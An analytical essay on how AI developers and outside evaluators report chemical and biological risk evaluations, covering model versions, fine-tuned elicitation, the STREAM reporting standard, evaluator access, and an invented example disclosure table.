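| RNA sequence modelling and design | CB-2 | Final | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | The 75th percentile, then the top participant |
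| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Final | Above a standard protein model | The standard protein model's score |

The third column is vague for the CB-1 tests because Anthropic doesn't identify which model version produced each score. In the card's summary, it writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it writes that several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals had lowered the results. One of the long virology tasks cleared its threshold by only 0.01, so a change of version could easily have changed the result. No decision depended on this, since Anthropic was already treating the model as CB-1.

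The choice of version matters more for CB-2, which Anthropic ruled out. The company relied heavily on exercises in which experts worked with the model, generally using the earlier helpful-only version. The experts found that it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor scientific judgment, and these weaknesses are Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But the company suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the final model. Part of the evidence for ruling out CB-2 therefore comes from a version that may be less capable than the released one. Anthropic considers this problem modest because it sees similar weaknesses in the final model.

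The biology section does not describe a version of the model trained on tasks like the ones in the tests, or the data and computing used to remove refusals. Anthropic writes that better prompts and tools partly correct the model's failures, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". Someone who stole the weights could try to close those gaps with a few weeks of training on good examples, and the results with prompts and tools do not show whether that would work.

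One of the CB-2 tests comes close to the side-by-side comparison needed to interpret a tuned score. Anthropic ran the RNA task once in the ordinary way and once after giving the model eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The second run also had 24 hours and two million tokens, compared with two hours and one million in the first, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement. Comparing the December and April results for o3 has the same problem, but readers can at least see it in Anthropic's test because Anthropic published both budgets.

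The company also disclosed that it had updated its software for the virology questions. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and both models score far above the experts' average. But with a cutoff at 0.57, the update alone would have changed which model passed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, places that model at CB-1 as well. It also states that a helpful-only variant was tested on running simulated influence campaigns. The August edition of Anthropic's periodic *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what it redacts.

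By November, the remaining gap in disclosure concerned the result that would cross a threshold more than the model tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He quotes a description of an exercise in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported serious problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic didn't necessarily attribute to the model's ability. If the tools held the teams back, better elicitation might have raised the scores, but outsiders can't judge how much higher scores would have mattered without a stated cutoff.

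OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is clearer on this point because it gives an indicative threshold for each set of biology questions. But it too reports no biology score from a copy of the model tuned on similar questions.

### What the STREAM standard requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get full marks. Most criteria have a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

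Three criteria cover elicitation. First, a developer must identify the versions it tested and say whether one of them is the released version. If none is, full credit requires an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's. Second, the developer must list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempts to bypass them. Third, it must list its elicitation methods, including any fine-tuning. For full credit, it must also describe the tuning dataset, how it designed the prompts, and the limits on computing time. McCaslin and colleagues adopt Adler's point that the words "custom fine-tuning" are much less informative than an account of the data and methods.

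A separate criterion covers other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. The developer must either give the results or state that it ran no such tests, and it can get full credit in the second case by explaining why. A company could therefore satisfy all of these criteria by tuning a model, describing the dataset, publishing only the tuned score and explaining why it ran no other version. The checklist also does not require the company to say how closely the tuning data resembled the test. Readers need both this information and the untuned score to distinguish a model's ability from its familiarity with the test, so the standard should require the untuned score for tuned models.

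*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. No report gave full details of elicitation for any test, and none stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for the long-form questions, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write the standard, and the scoring took some judgment, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

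Their best example is the format of a virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. It noted that it had used a format with one correct option per question, but didn't explain how this might affect the result. When SecureBio, which created the test, later used the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that the easier format did not show.

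Companies have a reason to hold back some of what STREAM calls for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the industry's own guidance for biological tests, sorts information by who should see it. Even a high-level description of model enhancements, which presumably include fine-tuning, should go only to trusted networks, and training data should stay private. A dataset that makes a model better at dangerous biology would help an attacker, but the number of examples, their general source and their overlap with the test reveal very little. OpenAI named most of its biology training sets for gpt-oss without publishing the private ones. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the report.

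### What outside evaluators can do and publish

Outside evaluators could check a developer's tuning or do their own, but they often lack the access to do either. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it for 10 business days through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. An evaluator with this kind of access can try new prompts and build better tools, but can change the model's weights only if the developer also offers fine-tuning. METR was assessing whether the model would speed up AI research, and said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

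The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This gives METR a veto over what appears under its name, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

SecureBio has more freedom to publish and has released reports on OpenAI's models separately from the company. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, along with its own rules on independence and transparency. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included a version without refusals, which OpenAI had made. An evaluator in this position can report which variants it received and how often they refused, as SecureBio did, but it can't show what further training would have added.

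The terms for outside evaluators changed in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

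If employee-like access extends to training systems, an evaluator could examine how a company tuned a model, or even request a tuning run. That would be a considerable improvement on ten days with an API. Companies may still redact more about tuning than about anything else, because they tend to treat training data and computing budgets as confidential. When METR had to cut a passage from its review of gpt-oss, it told readers what kind of material was missing. A similar note beside every redaction would let readers judge how much was withheld.

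Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. An evaluator that tunes a model should publish the same details about the tuning as a developer would.

### A worked disclosure entry

The details that matter for a tuned score fit in a short table. In this invented example, a developer keeps its weights secure but wants to know what a thief could do with them.

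| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 200 private questions with written answers, on finding faults in laboratory protocols |
| Indicative threshold | 60%, the 80th percentile among 25 PhD scientists, fixed before testing |
| Score of the released version | 34%, with 30 refusals counted as wrong |
| Score of the helpful-only version | 41% |
| Score of the helpful-only version after tuning | 49%, with a margin of error of 7 points |
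| Tuning data | 2,400 questions with answers: 1,800 adapted from published troubleshooting guides and 600 by eight hired scientists |
| Distance from the test | Same skill and answer format, different writers and protocols; the developer searched for overlap and removed nine near-copies |
| Method and computing budget | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning; 25,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $50,000 |
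| Choice of tuned version | Best of six on 200 of the 2,400 questions, which the developer kept out of training; one run on the test |
| Held-out check | 100 new questions by other writers: 40% before tuning, 45% after |
| Claim | Rule-out: a thief with $50,000 for computing and similar data could not tune the model to 60% |
| Result that would have defeated the claim | A tuned score within its margin of error of 60% |

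Which of the three scores matters depends on the threat. The 41% is the relevant score for users who get past the refusals on the company's website, and the 49% is the relevant score for theft of the model. If the developer had published only the 34%, the model would have seemed 26 points below the threshold, although the relevant gap for theft is 11 points.

The data and budget limit the claim, so it doesn't cover a state laboratory with private records of failed experiments or a group with $1 million to spend. A reader who thinks such attackers are likely can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the scores.

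Tuning added eight points on the test and five on the new questions. The three-point difference can't be attributed to familiarity with the test's style, because 100 questions are too few to measure a difference that small. The rule-out claim doesn't depend on this explanation, since familiarity could only have raised the tuned score, and 49% is still too low.

The check would matter much more if the tuned copy had scored 70% on the test but still only 45% on the new questions. The developer could no longer use the test to rule out the capability, but it would have good reason to suspect that the copy had learned patterns specific to the test more than the skill. With both scores in the entry, readers could see this too and ask for a larger set of new questions before anyone called the model dangerous.
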